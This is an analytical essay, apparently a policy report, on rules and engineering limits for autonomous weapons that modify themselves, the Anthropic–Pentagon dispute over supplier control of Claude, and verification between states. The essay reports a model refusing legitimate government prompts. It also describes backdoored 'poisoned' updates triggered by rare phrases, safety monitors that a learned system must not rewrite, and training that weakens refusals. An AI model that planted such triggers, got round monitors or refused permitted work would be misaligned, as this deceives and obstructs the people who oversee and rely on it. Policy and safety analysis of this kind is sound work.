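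France rejects fully autonomous lethal weapons that could alter their own rules or mission. In 2021 its Defence Ethics Committee, which advises the armed forces minister, described such weapons as able to change their own operating rules, particularly for engaging targets, beyond a framework that people had set. This description allows some adaptation within that framework.

Clause III.7.C of the December 2025 draft by the GGE on LAWS says that states should ensure that a weapon's mission parameters "cannot significantly be modified by the system without human intervention". This expressly includes changes made through real-time machine learning. Unlike the Chinese criterion, the clause applies whether or not anyone expected the change.

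The group's September 2026 report appears to have kept this clause as paragraph 36D. In a United Nations transcript from the last day, Turkey says it understands 36D to permit autonomous functions, including for self-protection and navigation, within mission parameters that a human has already authorised. The chair had described the latest changes to what seems to be the same paragraph as mainly stylistic, according to another UN transcript. Since "material" had by then replaced words such as "substantially", the adopted clause probably concerns material changes.

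The clause does not bind anyone yet. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) calls the report a significant diplomatic breakthrough, but the report contains elements for a possible instrument. Before the session, the ICRC (2026) urged states to retain the elements already in the draft. According to a third United Nations transcript, the ICRC said during the debate that the control measures were a minimum and could not be optional, while Canada denied that they were existing or cumulative obligations.

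### A threshold that moves by itself

Suppose a commander sends the drone along a road that 500 civilian vehicles and 20 tanks will use during the mission. With a threshold of 0.95, it recognises 16 of the tanks and wrongly flags five civilian vehicles (1%) as tanks. A rule in its software lowers the threshold if it finds fewer tanks than intelligence predicted, and this happens during the mission. The drone's target list, area and flight time stay the same, but it now recognises 19 tanks and wrongly flags 20 civilian vehicles (4%).

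The draft does not define "mission parameter", so it is unclear whether one has changed. The preceding clause, III.7.B, lists types of targets, duration, geographical scope and number of engagements. If these are the mission parameters, the drone has altered none of them, and III.7.C does not apply even though four times as many civilian vehicles are in danger.

Limiting the number of attacks would help less than it seems to. Suppose the drone may attack only ten times and attacks flagged vehicles in the order it encounters them. Before the change, five of the 21 flagged vehicles were civilian, so about two of the ten attacks would hit civilian vehicles. After the change, 20 of the 39 flagged vehicles are civilian, so about five would.

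A wider reading seems better, though a government could defend the narrow one. Machine learning typically changes a model's parameters or settings and rarely changes the boundary of a permitted area, so the words about real-time learning would have little effect if the clause covered only the four items in III.7.B. The commander may also have chosen the 0.95 threshold because families use the road. Deveraux (2026), in a monograph on how armed forces should employ autonomous weapons, treats mission parameters as something people shape and holds operators accountable for the missions they authorise. That usage would naturally cover a threshold chosen by a commander.

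| Rule | What matters | Does it forbid the lower threshold, or require a new review? |
|---|---|---|
| China's 2018 criterion | New functions or capabilities beyond human expectations | Probably not, since engineers wrote the rule that lowered it |
| France's 2021 description | Changes to operating rules beyond a set framework | Only if people had set a minimum threshold |
| III.7.C, read narrowly | Targets, duration, area and number of attacks | No |
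| III.7.C, read widely | Any setting that people fixed for the mission | Yes, if the change is significant |
| The 2023 paper's test for a new review | More risk to civilians than reviewers had considered | Yes |

Other words in III.7.C could also permit the change. If it happened in ten small steps, each would raise the number of mistakes by only about 15%, so each might fall short of "significantly", as could happen with a series of small updates. Acheson reports that some participants at the January consultation were already concerned about that word. A state might also argue that the commander supplied the "human intervention" by switching on the adaptive mode before launch. Turkey's reading lends some support to this argument, under which a commander who authorised any threshold above 0.50 would have authorised almost any change.

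The word "cannot" is stronger. A unit could not satisfy it by promising to leave the learning function off, because the weapon would still be able to change itself.

Elsewhere in the draft, III.7.B gives some protection by asking states to ensure that users can adequately anticipate and control a weapon's effects. A commander who expected five mistakes and got 20 has not adequately anticipated those effects. But it would be simpler for III.7.C to cover any change that affects which objects the weapon attacks, compared with the version that people approved.

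### What engineers can do to limit change

The most direct limit is to freeze the model by storing its parameters where the drone's software can read them but not rewrite them. This keeps the fielded model identical to the one that testers examined, although proving this to another state is a separate problem. Freezing does not keep the model accurate in conditions outside its training, such as snow or new camouflage, where ARI warns that performance degrades "unpredictably and without warning".

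Freezing the model also leaves everything around it free to change. In the road example, the threshold could change while the recogniser's parameters stayed the same. A frozen language model that advises a headquarters can still give different answers next week if it reads notes it saved this week. EJIL: Talk! points out that in a network of sensors and weapons, which sensor spots a target and which one confirms it may vary with circumstances. Even if every model in such a network were frozen, the network as a whole could behave in a way that nobody tested.

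Signed updates can protect the settings as well as the model. The office that approves a version uses a formula to compute a short number, called a hash, from all the version's files, then signs the hash with a secret key. When the drone starts up, it recalculates the hash and checks the signature. If one parameter or the threshold differs, the hashes do not match and the drone does not load the files. This stops an enemy, a hurried unit or the drone itself from installing an unapproved version. US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 already calls for anti-tamper mechanisms in proportion to the possible consequences.

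A signature proves who approved a version, but not that the version is any good. A start-up check also misses later changes that the software makes in working memory, so the drone could lower its threshold in flight and pass the check again the next morning. Engineers can repeat the check during the mission, but only for files and settings that are supposed to stay fixed.

If the armed forces want some adaptation, designers can limit it. They might let the threshold move between 0.93 and 0.97 by no more than 0.005 per flight, and test the drone at both ends of that range. This prevents the threshold from gradually falling towards 0.50. But limiting the threshold does not limit the harm the drone can do, because a threshold of 0.93 may be safe on an empty road and dangerous on a crowded one. An enemy who understood the rule could also use decoys to push the threshold to whichever end of the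 range suited them.

A stricter version would let the drone become more cautious by raising its threshold without asking, but require a person's approval to lower it. The 2023 paper cites a similar distinction by the lawyer William Boothby, who would accept a weapon that learns to recognise civilians more reliably but not one that loosens limits reflecting the law. The stricter version protects the people in the lorries but lets more tanks through, and an enemy might find a way to make the drone too cautious to attack anything.

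Designers can also put a monitor between the learned part and the weapon. This is a short, hand-written program that checks each attack the learned part proposes against fixed rules and can block it. American F-16s have a comparable system that takes over the controls if the aircraft is about to hit the ground and the pilot has not reacted. A monitor can be reliable because it does so little that engineers can test it thoroughly, but it must run where the learned part cannot rewrite it.

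The drone's monitor could enforce the limits on area, time and number of attacks, as well as the minimum threshold, but it could not catch a misidentified lorry. Adding a different type of sensor would help. If a heat sensor wrongly confirmed one in ten of the camera's mistakes, the number of misidentified vehicles would fall from 20 to two. This assumes that the sensors fail independently, but both could misidentify a lorry towing a gun. Designers also need to decide what the system does after the monitor blocks an action. A drone can fly home, but if a ship's gun stops firing at an incoming missile, the missile may hit the ship.

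Drift detection means comparing a system's inputs and behavior in use with those in testing. On the road, the number of flagged vehicles rose from 21 to 39, which should raise an alarm. However, the arrival of more tanks could produce the same increase, so somebody has to check the vehicles to find out the cause. Detection also needs enough cases to show a pattern, so the system will already have made some mistakes by the time drift is detected. If an enemy uses a rare trick only once, there may be no visible trend.

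When an alarm goes off, the drone can be returned to its last approved version. DoW's *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), a Pentagon instruction, requires software to have rollback and recovery mechanisms. (DoW stands for Department of War, the Trump administration's preferred name for the Department of Defense.) Rollback removes whatever the drone learned, including anything useful, and cannot undo harm to people it has already hit. It can also conflict with security measures based on software signing. Older versions still carry valid signatures, so careful engineers may program the drone to refuse them in case an enemy loads one with a known fault. They then need a special procedure for restoring an approved older version.

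A useful variation is to undo a drone's changes to itself automatically after every flight, unless a person tests them and chooses to keep them. The drone could still adapt in unsafe ways during a forty-minute flight, but errors could not build up from one flight to the next.

### When AI writes the software

AI can also change a weapon from outside, by writing its code. The National Academies' *Defense Software for a Contested Future* (2025) describes how AI tools have gone from writing short snippets to writing nearly complete applications, and can also write tests and review code. If a headquarters let a coding agent send fixes to drones in flight without an engineer's approval, the agent and the drones would form a system that modified itself, even if the drones' recognisers stayed fixed.

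The Pentagon's instruction, which has applied since 8 September 2026, requires at a minimum that a person review and approve AI-generated changes to "security- or safety-critical functionality". The Pentagon treats AI-generated code, including automated tests, as "unverified input" that must undergo the same or similar review and security testing as human-written code. The instruction does not expressly require a person to approve all other AI-generated changes, and it encourages automation throughout.

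Much therefore depends on who decides what is safety-critical. A change to the drone's rectangle or threshold should clearly count. Suppose a coding agent tidies up the operator's map by giving lorries and tanks the same symbol. A team could easily class this as a display change, but an operator who relies on the map would lose the chance to notice a mistake. It would be safer to treat anything an operator uses to judge an attack as safety-critical.

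The instruction also requires teams to verify an AI-enabled capability's performance before deployment and to monitor it continuously in operation. These requirements should apply to a drone whose recogniser changes in flight, although the instruction has no specific rule on weapons that learn in the field. The instruction does not cover software that the Pentagon develops with certain research and prototype funds until that software moves into acquisition or operational use. A team could therefore use AI to build most of a prototype under looser rules, and reviewers would then have to review the whole program at once.

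Requiring human approval for changes is only as effective as the review behind it. GovCIO Media's *Federal Developers Treat AI Like a Junior Engineer* reports that teams at the Naval Surface Warfare Center's Dahlgren division, a US Navy weapons laboratory, reject about 70% of AI-generated code before it reaches production. This suggests that reviewers there do not approve code automatically, but it does not show how many faults remain in the 30% they accept. More code can also mean more missed faults. If AI lets an office produce ten times as much code with the same rate of faults, and reviewers still catch nine dangerous faults in ten, ten times as many will get through.

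AI-written tests can also repeat errors in the code they check. Suppose a coding agent misreads the rule about the permitted area and writes code that checks the drone's position only at launch. If the same agent writes the test, the test may check the position only at launch too, and the faulty code will pass. A person who knows the rule itself, and not only the agent's explanation of it, should write at least the tests for the drone's limits.

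Under the instruction, developers remain "fully accountable" for code that AI generates or modifies. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*, takes this to mean that personnel could be held responsible if things go badly. Holding them responsible is fair if they had time to understand what they approved. An engineer whose manager expects them to approve thousands of lines in a morning is in much the same position as an operator who must decide in ten seconds from one symbol on a screen.

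Teams must also record which models, versions and significant datasets they used to generate or test software. Code.mil's *AI & Agentic Workflow Design and Governance* explains that code an agent writes or substantially modifies has a different origin from human work, which complicates the usual list of a program's components. The record would let investigators find every weapon containing code from a model that later proved faulty.

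### A ban or bounded permission

A complete ban on self-modification would have several advantages. Weapons would stay as lawyers and testers approved them, all the drones in a fleet would be the same, and investigators could examine the exact version involved in a bad strike. Nobody would have to argue about whether a change was significant. Since no state is publicly known to rely on weapons that retrain their own target recognisers, states would also give up little today by banning them.

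The ban would be too broad if it covered every adjustment. A radar that raises its detection threshold in heavy rain changes one of its own settings without human approval, and it would work worse if it had to wait for approval. In the September talks, Singapore argued that people could not meaningfully intervene in air defence when threats arrive within seconds. The same must be true of approving adjustments one at a time. Any workable ban would need exceptions for such adjustments, and by defining those exceptions states would create a system of bounded permission anyway.

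Supporters of wider permission can also argue that an enemy whose weapons learn in the field will adapt faster. This is plausible for jamming and aiming, where feedback is quick and clear. It is much less convincing for recognising targets, because a single drone sees few examples and has no reliable way to tell which of its identifications were right. Engineers who collect pictures from a hundred drones, label them and send out a new model the next morning may well build a better recogniser. They lose this advantage if jamming lasts for days, and an army that expects such jamming must accept either a less capable drone or a greater risk to civilians.

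The line should probably fall between how a weapon carries out an attack and what it is allowed to attack. States could permit a drone to adapt its flight controls, navigation and resistance to jamming, within ranges that engineers have tested and with a monitor that the learned part cannot change. They could forbid it to extend its targets, area or duration, lower its threshold or retrain its recogniser unless a person approves that specific change. Turkey's exception for self-protection needs more care than its exception for navigation, because a drone that protects itself by learning which vehicles to shoot at, rather than only by dodging missiles, is choosing targets.

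## Whether the supplier or the armed forces may change a model

An army that requires a person to approve every change to a model may still disagree with the model's maker about whose approval counts. The Pentagon and Anthropic, the American company that makes the language model Claude, have disagreed about this since late 2025. Anthropic wanted to keep two limits on how the armed forces used Claude, and the Pentagon wanted the law to be the only limit.

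### What a supplier can control

Suppose a headquarters uses a targeting adviser built on a commercial language model. The supplier can forbid certain uses in the contract and train the model to refuse certain requests. It can also run filters, separate programs that check requests and answers and block some of them. Later it can replace the model with a new version or stop providing it. The power this gives the supplier depends mostly on whose computers run the model.

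| Lever | On the supplier's own cloud | On the military's network |
|---|---|---|
| Trained-in refusals | Apply, and may change with each new version | Apply until the military retrains or replaces the model |
| Usage terms | The supplier can look for breaches and close the account | The supplier may never learn of a breach |
| Filters | The supplier runs and adjusts them | The military can control them |
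| Updates | The supplier can install them, perhaps without notice | The military can test a new version and decline it |
| Withdrawal | The supplier can stop the service at once | The supplier can withhold support and new versions, but the existing copy keeps working |

Many arrangements fall between the two columns because a contractor or cloud company runs the model for the armed forces and so has some of these means of control.

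Claude Gov, Anthropic's version of Claude for national security agencies, is close to the right-hand column. In the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), Judge Rita Lin treated it as undisputed that Anthropic could not alter a model or shut it down once the Pentagon had deployed it. The company also could not see officials' prompts. A monitor scored prompts for risk, but it could not block anything, and Anthropic could not read the scores. Anthropic therefore had to rely on the Pentagon's promise to follow the usage terms. It had influence mainly during training and whenever the Pentagon wanted a newer model.

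A model can also refuse requests that nobody intended it to refuse. In 2025 the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic worked with the agency and other companies to fix the problem. A similar fault in a model that advises on targeting might first appear during an operation, so testers need to look for refusals as well as wrong answers.

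To change a model, even one running on its own network, an army needs access to the parameters and a licence that allows retraining. Further training can weaken refusals, but it can also alter other behaviour unintentionally, as happened with the models trained to write insecure code. An army that starts from a model with openly published parameters avoids most of the supplier's controls, though not the refusals already trained into the model.

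### From "any lawful use" to a blacklist

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. By January 2026 their terms of use allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon did not at first treat these limits as a security risk. It cleared Anthropic for Top Secret work after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed an agreement worth up to $200 million.

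That autumn, the two sides discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, a platform meant to give the Pentagon's three million staff access to AI models. Officials asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". The company gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, later told the court that Anthropic's leaders had wanted officials to call them in real time for any exception. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) denies that the company ever asked for a role in approving operations.

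Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then made the demand general policy. In an AI strategy that the Department of War (2026) issued on 9 January, he told officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days, and to use models free from usage policies that might limit lawful military applications. According to Defense One (2026), a use of AI would have to meet only the legal standard for force in general, not a higher standard specific to AI.

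Relations worsened after an Anthropic executive asked a contractor about Claude's part in a sensitive operation abroad, reportedly the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. According to *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the news site Bot Mutiny's account of the later appeal, Michael wrote that the question raised doubts about whether the company would disable its software. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use.

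On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of the model. If it refused, he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act, a law for compelling companies to supply essential goods, to obtain Claude without the restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

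At 3:47 p.m. on the day of the deadline, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. On 3 March he formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws. The Pentagon also cancelled the $200 million agreement. Yet on 4 March Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a new contract.

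### Why two courts disagreed

Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March, because challenges under the two laws go to different courts.

On 27 August Judge Lin set aside the designation made under one law, which covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. Lin ruled that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a chance to respond beforehand. Lin also found that Hegseth had no legal power to stop contractors from doing unrelated business with the company.

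Michael had warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. By the time Lin ruled, government lawyers had dropped that argument and said their real concern was a "poisoned" update. They also conceded that Claude was inherently no riskier than any other opaque model, so their remaining objection was that they distrusted the company.

The second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, has a broader definition. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under this act by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny reports that the majority thought the act covered anyone who might manipulate a product so that it would not work, whatever their motive. The judges wrote that the Pentagon could not rely on AI systems "trapped in amber". It would therefore need new versions of Claude, each of which Anthropic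 shapes through training. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress meant the act to cover intentional subversion and deception, not a contractor that openly enforces terms the government dislikes. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, likewise argues that the majority relied on a dictionary when Congress's own words supported a different reading.

The appeals court said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower law, so the rulings conflict less than they seem to. But the later ruling keeps Anthropic out of the Pentagon's supply chain. On 13 October the company asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (petition quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The request was still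 pending on 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the court would probably grant it.

It is reasonable in principle to fear a poisoned update from any supplier, including those that accept the Pentagon's terms. A supplier could train a model to misbehave only when a request contains a rare phrase, and testers would probably miss it. As Anthropic's lawyers pointed out, a real saboteur would have signed the contract without complaint.

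### What other suppliers agreed to

Hegseth told Amodei in February that other vendors had never raised Anthropic's concerns. OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon around the time the government broke with Anthropic. In an internal memo published in the press, Amodei dismissed the "safety layer" reportedly included in that deal as "safety theater", though he was not a neutral judge of a rival. In May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight AI companies to put their models on its classified networks. The White House summary, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*, omits the companies' names and their terms.

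The 180 days in Hegseth's policy ended on 8 July, so these contracts should now contain "any lawful use" language unless officials made exceptions. The other suppliers have therefore probably signed the terms that Anthropic refused. But a company can sign that clause and still deliver a model that declines some lawful requests, because the clause governs what the customer may do, not how the model responds. A safety layer could have the same effect, depending on who runs it. Without the full contracts and some test results, it is hard to tell whether the other companies dropped their limits or now enforce them through software instead of the contract.

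### What NSPM-11 demands of suppliers

The June memorandum that ordered a rewrite of Directive 3000.09 also set rules for every AI supplier. In it, the White House tells agencies to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that when the armed forces depend on an AI system, no company or adversary can prevent its use, disable or degrade it, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval.

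The word "capability" makes the rule stricter than a ban on bad conduct. A supplier that runs a model on its own cloud can switch it off regardless of the contract's terms. Read literally, the rule would require agencies to run any model they depend on where the supplier cannot access it.

The rule applies less clearly to refusals. A model that declines to help plan a lawful strike could be said to prevent its own use. But if testers knew about the refusal and officials accepted the model anyway, the government has arguably approved the refusal. "Materially" is as vague here as in the rules on modified weapons. A new version that gives more cautious legal advice might or might not count.

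The rule limits changes by suppliers but not by the government. The memorandum also lets agencies customise AI technologies or develop their own where commercial products are unsuitable. It does not require them to tell the supplier what they changed, even though the supplier may be best placed to recognise a dangerous side effect.

Agency heads must also, as far as the law permits, end contracts with companies, including subcontractors, that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the memorandum's policies. Agencies may grant exceptions of up to a year for reasons such as operational needs or testing, and must report each exception to two of the president's assistants within 30 days.

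The government could already end contracts for its own convenience without proving a breach, so the clause mainly sets out when officials should use that power. The White House does not define a "pattern". A single refusal would be unlikely to qualify, but a company that kept the same restriction through several negotiations might. One of the policies is to make the most advanced models available "without delay", so repeated caution about releasing a model could also count.

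### Who should set the limits

The case for state control rests on democratic accountability and the need to plan. Voters can remove a president, and the president can dismiss a defense secretary, but neither voters nor the president chose Anthropic's executives. Soldiers also have to know before a battle what their equipment will do. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) argues that a vendor creates operational uncertainty when it keeps control over lawful uses of technology that a mission depends on.

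Anthropic's lack of a kill switch does not fully resolve this problem. If the targeting adviser ranks areas where drones will later choose their own targets, somebody has to decide whether that counts as "lethal autonomous warfare". An army that complies with its contracts would have to ask its lawyers, and perhaps the supplier, while the enemy advances. A supplier could also refuse to provide the next version just as the old one became obsolete.

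These are good reasons for the Pentagon to choose another supplier, but much weaker reasons for telling contractors to stop all business with Anthropic, including business unrelated to the armed forces. Anthropic accepted that the Pentagon could switch suppliers, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help it move off Claude.

Anthropic's case rests on its knowledge of its own product. In January Amodei wrote to Michael that the proposed limits came from the company's understanding of how its models behave and fail, not from second-guessing military operations. Anthropic considered Claude too unreliable for lethal autonomous warfare, where an error could kill civilians or American troops. If an engine maker warns that its engine fails above a certain altitude, an air force should listen, and it would be strange to force the company to supply the engine for higher flights anyway. Hegseth threatened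 to do the equivalent with Claude by using the Defense Production Act.

This argument may not hold for later models, which might pass the tests that Claude would fail now. It also supports the restriction on surveillance less well than the other restriction. Anthropic's main worry about surveillance was that AI makes possible things that existing law was not written to address. That may well be true, but it is a claim about what the law should be, and knowing how a model behaves gives a company no special authority on that question. Anthropic can still decline to sell, as any company can.

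Others do not want to leave the decision to either the supplier or the armed forces. The privacy group EPIC complains in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that NSPM-11 only "pays lip service" to constitutional rights and civil liberties. Two experts in the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* look to Congress to act next. Several senators have introduced bills to put limits on military AI into law.

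A law would bind every supplier and stay in force after a defense secretary or chief executive leaves. It would also narrow what an "any lawful use" clause permits without renegotiation, because a use that Congress forbids is no longer lawful. Without such a law, the clause can permit more over time, because the Pentagon can loosen its own policy on autonomous weapons and then use a supplier's model in ways the supplier did not expect when it signed.

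Legislatures seem the right place to settle the dispute over surveillance in particular, since it concerns citizens' rights more than a model's reliability. But they may not do so soon or clearly. Liang notes that the Senate committee's defence bill was less specific about domestic surveillance than other Democratic senators' proposals. Until Congress acts, a supplier's refusal can at least make the disagreement public.

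### Making models replaceable

A supplier's refusal would matter less if the armed forces could quickly switch to another model. Wei and Shu propose a design for this in response to the Anthropic dispute. Their goal is "decision sovereignty", meaning that the state keeps control over policy, task routing, model versions, limits, records and final approval, even when companies supply the models.

In Wei and Shu's design, the targeting adviser's model would work inside software that the state owns. That software would choose a model for each task and put the model's answers into a common format, then check them against the state's own rules and send doubtful or serious cases to people. Only an authorised person could turn a recommendation into an action. If a supplier withdrew, the state could switch to another model or continue with reduced functions. Wei and Shu suggest that buyers ask whether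 a mission could continue if one supplier changed its policy, withdrew its service or failed certification.

This is a useful test, and the Pentagon probably would not have passed it easily in March, when it allowed up to 180 days for removing Claude. In his January strategy, Hegseth had already told programme managers to require modular systems whose parts other companies can replace without the main contractor's help.

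However, two models that use the same format can still behave differently. To show that a replacement adviser gets fewer than one legal problem in 1,000 wrong, testers would need 2,995 correct answers in a row, as with the drone. If a lawyer takes ten minutes to check each answer, the test would take about 500 hours, or 21 working days for three lawyers. Hegseth's strategy calls for deploying new models within 30 days of their public release, so checking this one skill would take almost the whole period. Keeping a second model ready would double the work.

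The state's software can add limits to a model but cannot remove refusals the supplier trained into the model. Switching to another model helps only if that model does not refuse the same request. If every leading model refused to help with a certain kind of attack, the state would have to retrain one or build its own.

The design also suits a headquarters better than a weapon. Wei and Shu do not allow a model's output to trigger force directly, so their system could not run a drone that selects and attacks targets by itself. Engineers could still make such a drone's recogniser easy to swap, but a different recogniser would make different mistakes and probably need a new legal review.

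Wei and Shu would give the state control over the limits and the records of how officials applied them. This would prevent a company from overruling a commander, but it would also remove an outside party that might object to an unlawful or reckless use. Congress could partly make up for this by writing some of the limits into law and giving independent inspectors access to the records.

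## Whether states can check each other's limits on design and modification

Wei and Shu's design would leave a state in charge of its models, its limits and its records, and rival states would have to take its word for all three. The United Nations talks have produced plenty of text on what the limits on autonomous weapons should be, but no method of compliance verification, in which one state confirms that another keeps those limits. This differs from test and evaluation, in which a state checks that its own systems work.

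### What the expert group agreed in September

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons has 128 parties and decides by consensus, so any party can block a text. Its expert group on autonomous weapons met for 30 days between 2024 and 2026 and worked from a draft that the Dutch chair kept revising. The December 2025 version had five parts, covering the characterisation of lethal autonomous weapon systems; a restatement of existing law; prohibitions and measures for human control; reviews, testing and training; and responsibility.

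In that draft, the GGE on LAWS proposed no checks between states beyond encouraging the "voluntary exchange of relevant practices" on legal reviews, subject to national security and commercial secrecy. Under clause III.4, states were not to make, stockpile or transfer weapons that cannot be used lawfully. They were also to destroy any such weapons they had kept for training once they no longer needed them, but nobody would have inspected the stockpiles.

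The final report that the group adopted in September characterises autonomous weapons by what they can do. In a United Nations transcript, the chair explains that a system's purpose or primary function does not matter, and that the group did not adopt proposals based on either. On this reading, a drone that can pick its own targets is an autonomous weapon even if its owner promises that an operator will always pick them. Directive 3000.09 is more lenient, because a drone can avoid senior review if the Pentagon intends to use it only with an operator. Capability is a better test for an inspector, who can examine a drone's hardware and software but not its owner's intentions, although a software update can add the capability in minutes.

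According to Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026), the final version drops the draft's references to design and development, to ethical considerations, and to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. The report blames certain states, including Russia and the United States. The Washington Post, citing people familiar with the talks and documents it had seen, later reported that American and Russian diplomats made intensive revisions in the last 15 hours, according to Yu's *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'* (2026). Tan's *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (2026), a summary by China's state news agency, adds that the two countries each brought about ten lawyers to a closed meeting and that smaller delegations could not keep up. The deletions reportedly included a requirement that a person review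 targets identified by AI before a strike. Several of the deleted provisions resembled rules in the Pentagon's own directive, so the United States may have objected less to the rules than to accepting them internationally.

The rule against self-modification seems to have gone too. On the afternoon of 4 September, Turkey was still commenting on it as paragraph 36D. The following week, in a transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* preparations, France listed what the adopted report lacks. Its list includes limits on a system's changes to its own mission parameters and legal reviews of modified systems. The American delegate also named the review of modifications as a subject on which the group had run out of time. The two rules that bear most directly on modification therefore appear to have fallen out on the last night. (France did mention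 "verification measures" among the report's contents, but these are presumably national checks, since the chair's summary includes no checks between states.)

### The November mandate

The expert group could only make recommendations, so the next decision fell to the convention's review conference in Geneva in November. Support for a treaty had grown before the conference. In September 2025, 42 countries had declared themselves ready to negotiate from the draft, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). A year later Human Rights Watch counted 76, including 70 parties to the convention, a majority of its members.

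A majority is not enough under the consensus rule. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold 2026), written for Lex International, a group that wants a treaty, describes the last night of the talks. Earlier in the week, most states had backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. At about two in the morning on 21 November, the draft proposed to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, the draft said "elaborate" instead of "negotiate" and no longer mentioned prohibitions and restrictions.

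The expert group now has 2027 and 2028 to draft an instrument. Jurist reports that states put off deciding whether it will be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework until they finish. Any party can again refuse at that point.

The main positions differ on more than legal force:

- The United States prefers voluntary norms. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, citing NPR, says that it proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines.
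- Russia sees no need for new restrictions and wants each state to decide the forms and methods of human control for itself.
- China welcomed the September report and asked for a "mutually acceptable mandate", which committed it to very little.
- Austria, Belgium and Ireland, with Brazil, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama, led the push for a binding protocol.
- France wanted a hybrid of binding and non-binding parts, and Germany an "international instrument". Two EU diplomats told Politico that Britain resisted binding rules, as did Israel, Japan, South Korea and Turkey.

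Russia's position would be the hardest to reconcile with verification. If each state decides for itself what human control requires, inspectors have no common standard for showing that a state has violated the requirement. The American position leaves slightly more room for verification. In September the US delegate proposed that states voluntarily exchange information about how they apply humanitarian law to these weapons, and called this a confidence-building and transparency measure.

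### Declarations that states can join or leave

Outside the convention, governments have made non-binding commitments that cover design more fully. The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023 and issued a revised text that November. Nearly 60 states had endorsed it by late 2024, including most NATO members, Japan and South Korea, but China and Russia had not.

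Unlike the convention's drafts, the declaration covers all military AI, including decision support as well as weapons. Endorsing states say they will give each system a well-defined use, test it throughout its life cycle, and build it so that people can disengage or deactivate it if it behaves in unintended ways. For systems that learn or update continuously, they should ensure that critical safety features have not degraded. They also say they will publish appropriate information about how they do this, and each state decides what is appropriate.

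A separate series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) began in The Hague in 2023 and moved to Seoul in 2024. The United States supported the statements from both summits, while China supported only the first. *US, China Skip Joint AI Warfare Pledge As Global Divide Deepens* (Pandey, 2026) reports that neither country signed the statement at the third summit, in A Coruña in February 2026. Only 35 of the 85 countries there signed it. Capacity's *US and China snub military AI agreement at global summit* lists Britain, Canada, France, Germany, the Netherlands, South Korea and Ukraine among the signatories.

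American support has weakened in the UN General Assembly as well. In 2024 the United States voted for a resolution on AI in the military domain. A year later it voted against a similar one, alongside Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* quotes the US objection that the text risked starting down a path towards global governance of AI.

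At A Coruña, the Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, called the situation a "prisoner's dilemma". According to BTW Media, he meant that governments support responsible AI in theory but fear a disadvantage if their adversaries don't follow the same rules. In arms control, states usually address this dilemma through verification, because a state that can see its rival complying has less reason to break the rules first.

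### Why these limits are hard to verify

During the Cold War, American and Soviet satellites could count missile silos because silos were large, stayed in place and took months to build. A drone that waits for an operator can have the same camera, warhead and radio as one that does not, and changing one into the other need not take months. The Altius drones from the earlier example can already work either way, so a photograph of one does not show who will choose its targets.

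A state can also change the software after an inspector leaves. If a treaty required a threshold of at least 0.95, a technician could set the drone to 0.95 on the morning of the visit and to 0.70 that evening.

The third difficulty is secrecy. An inspector who had the drone's recogniser could run millions of altered pictures through it and find a paint pattern that hides tanks from it. The states most anxious to inspect are likely enemies, which could also gain most from what they found. In September, Turkey put on record that nobody should read the report as requiring states to share proprietary technologies, source code or training data. Many other governments would probably say the same if asked to open their code to a rival.

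### Sealed records of each attack

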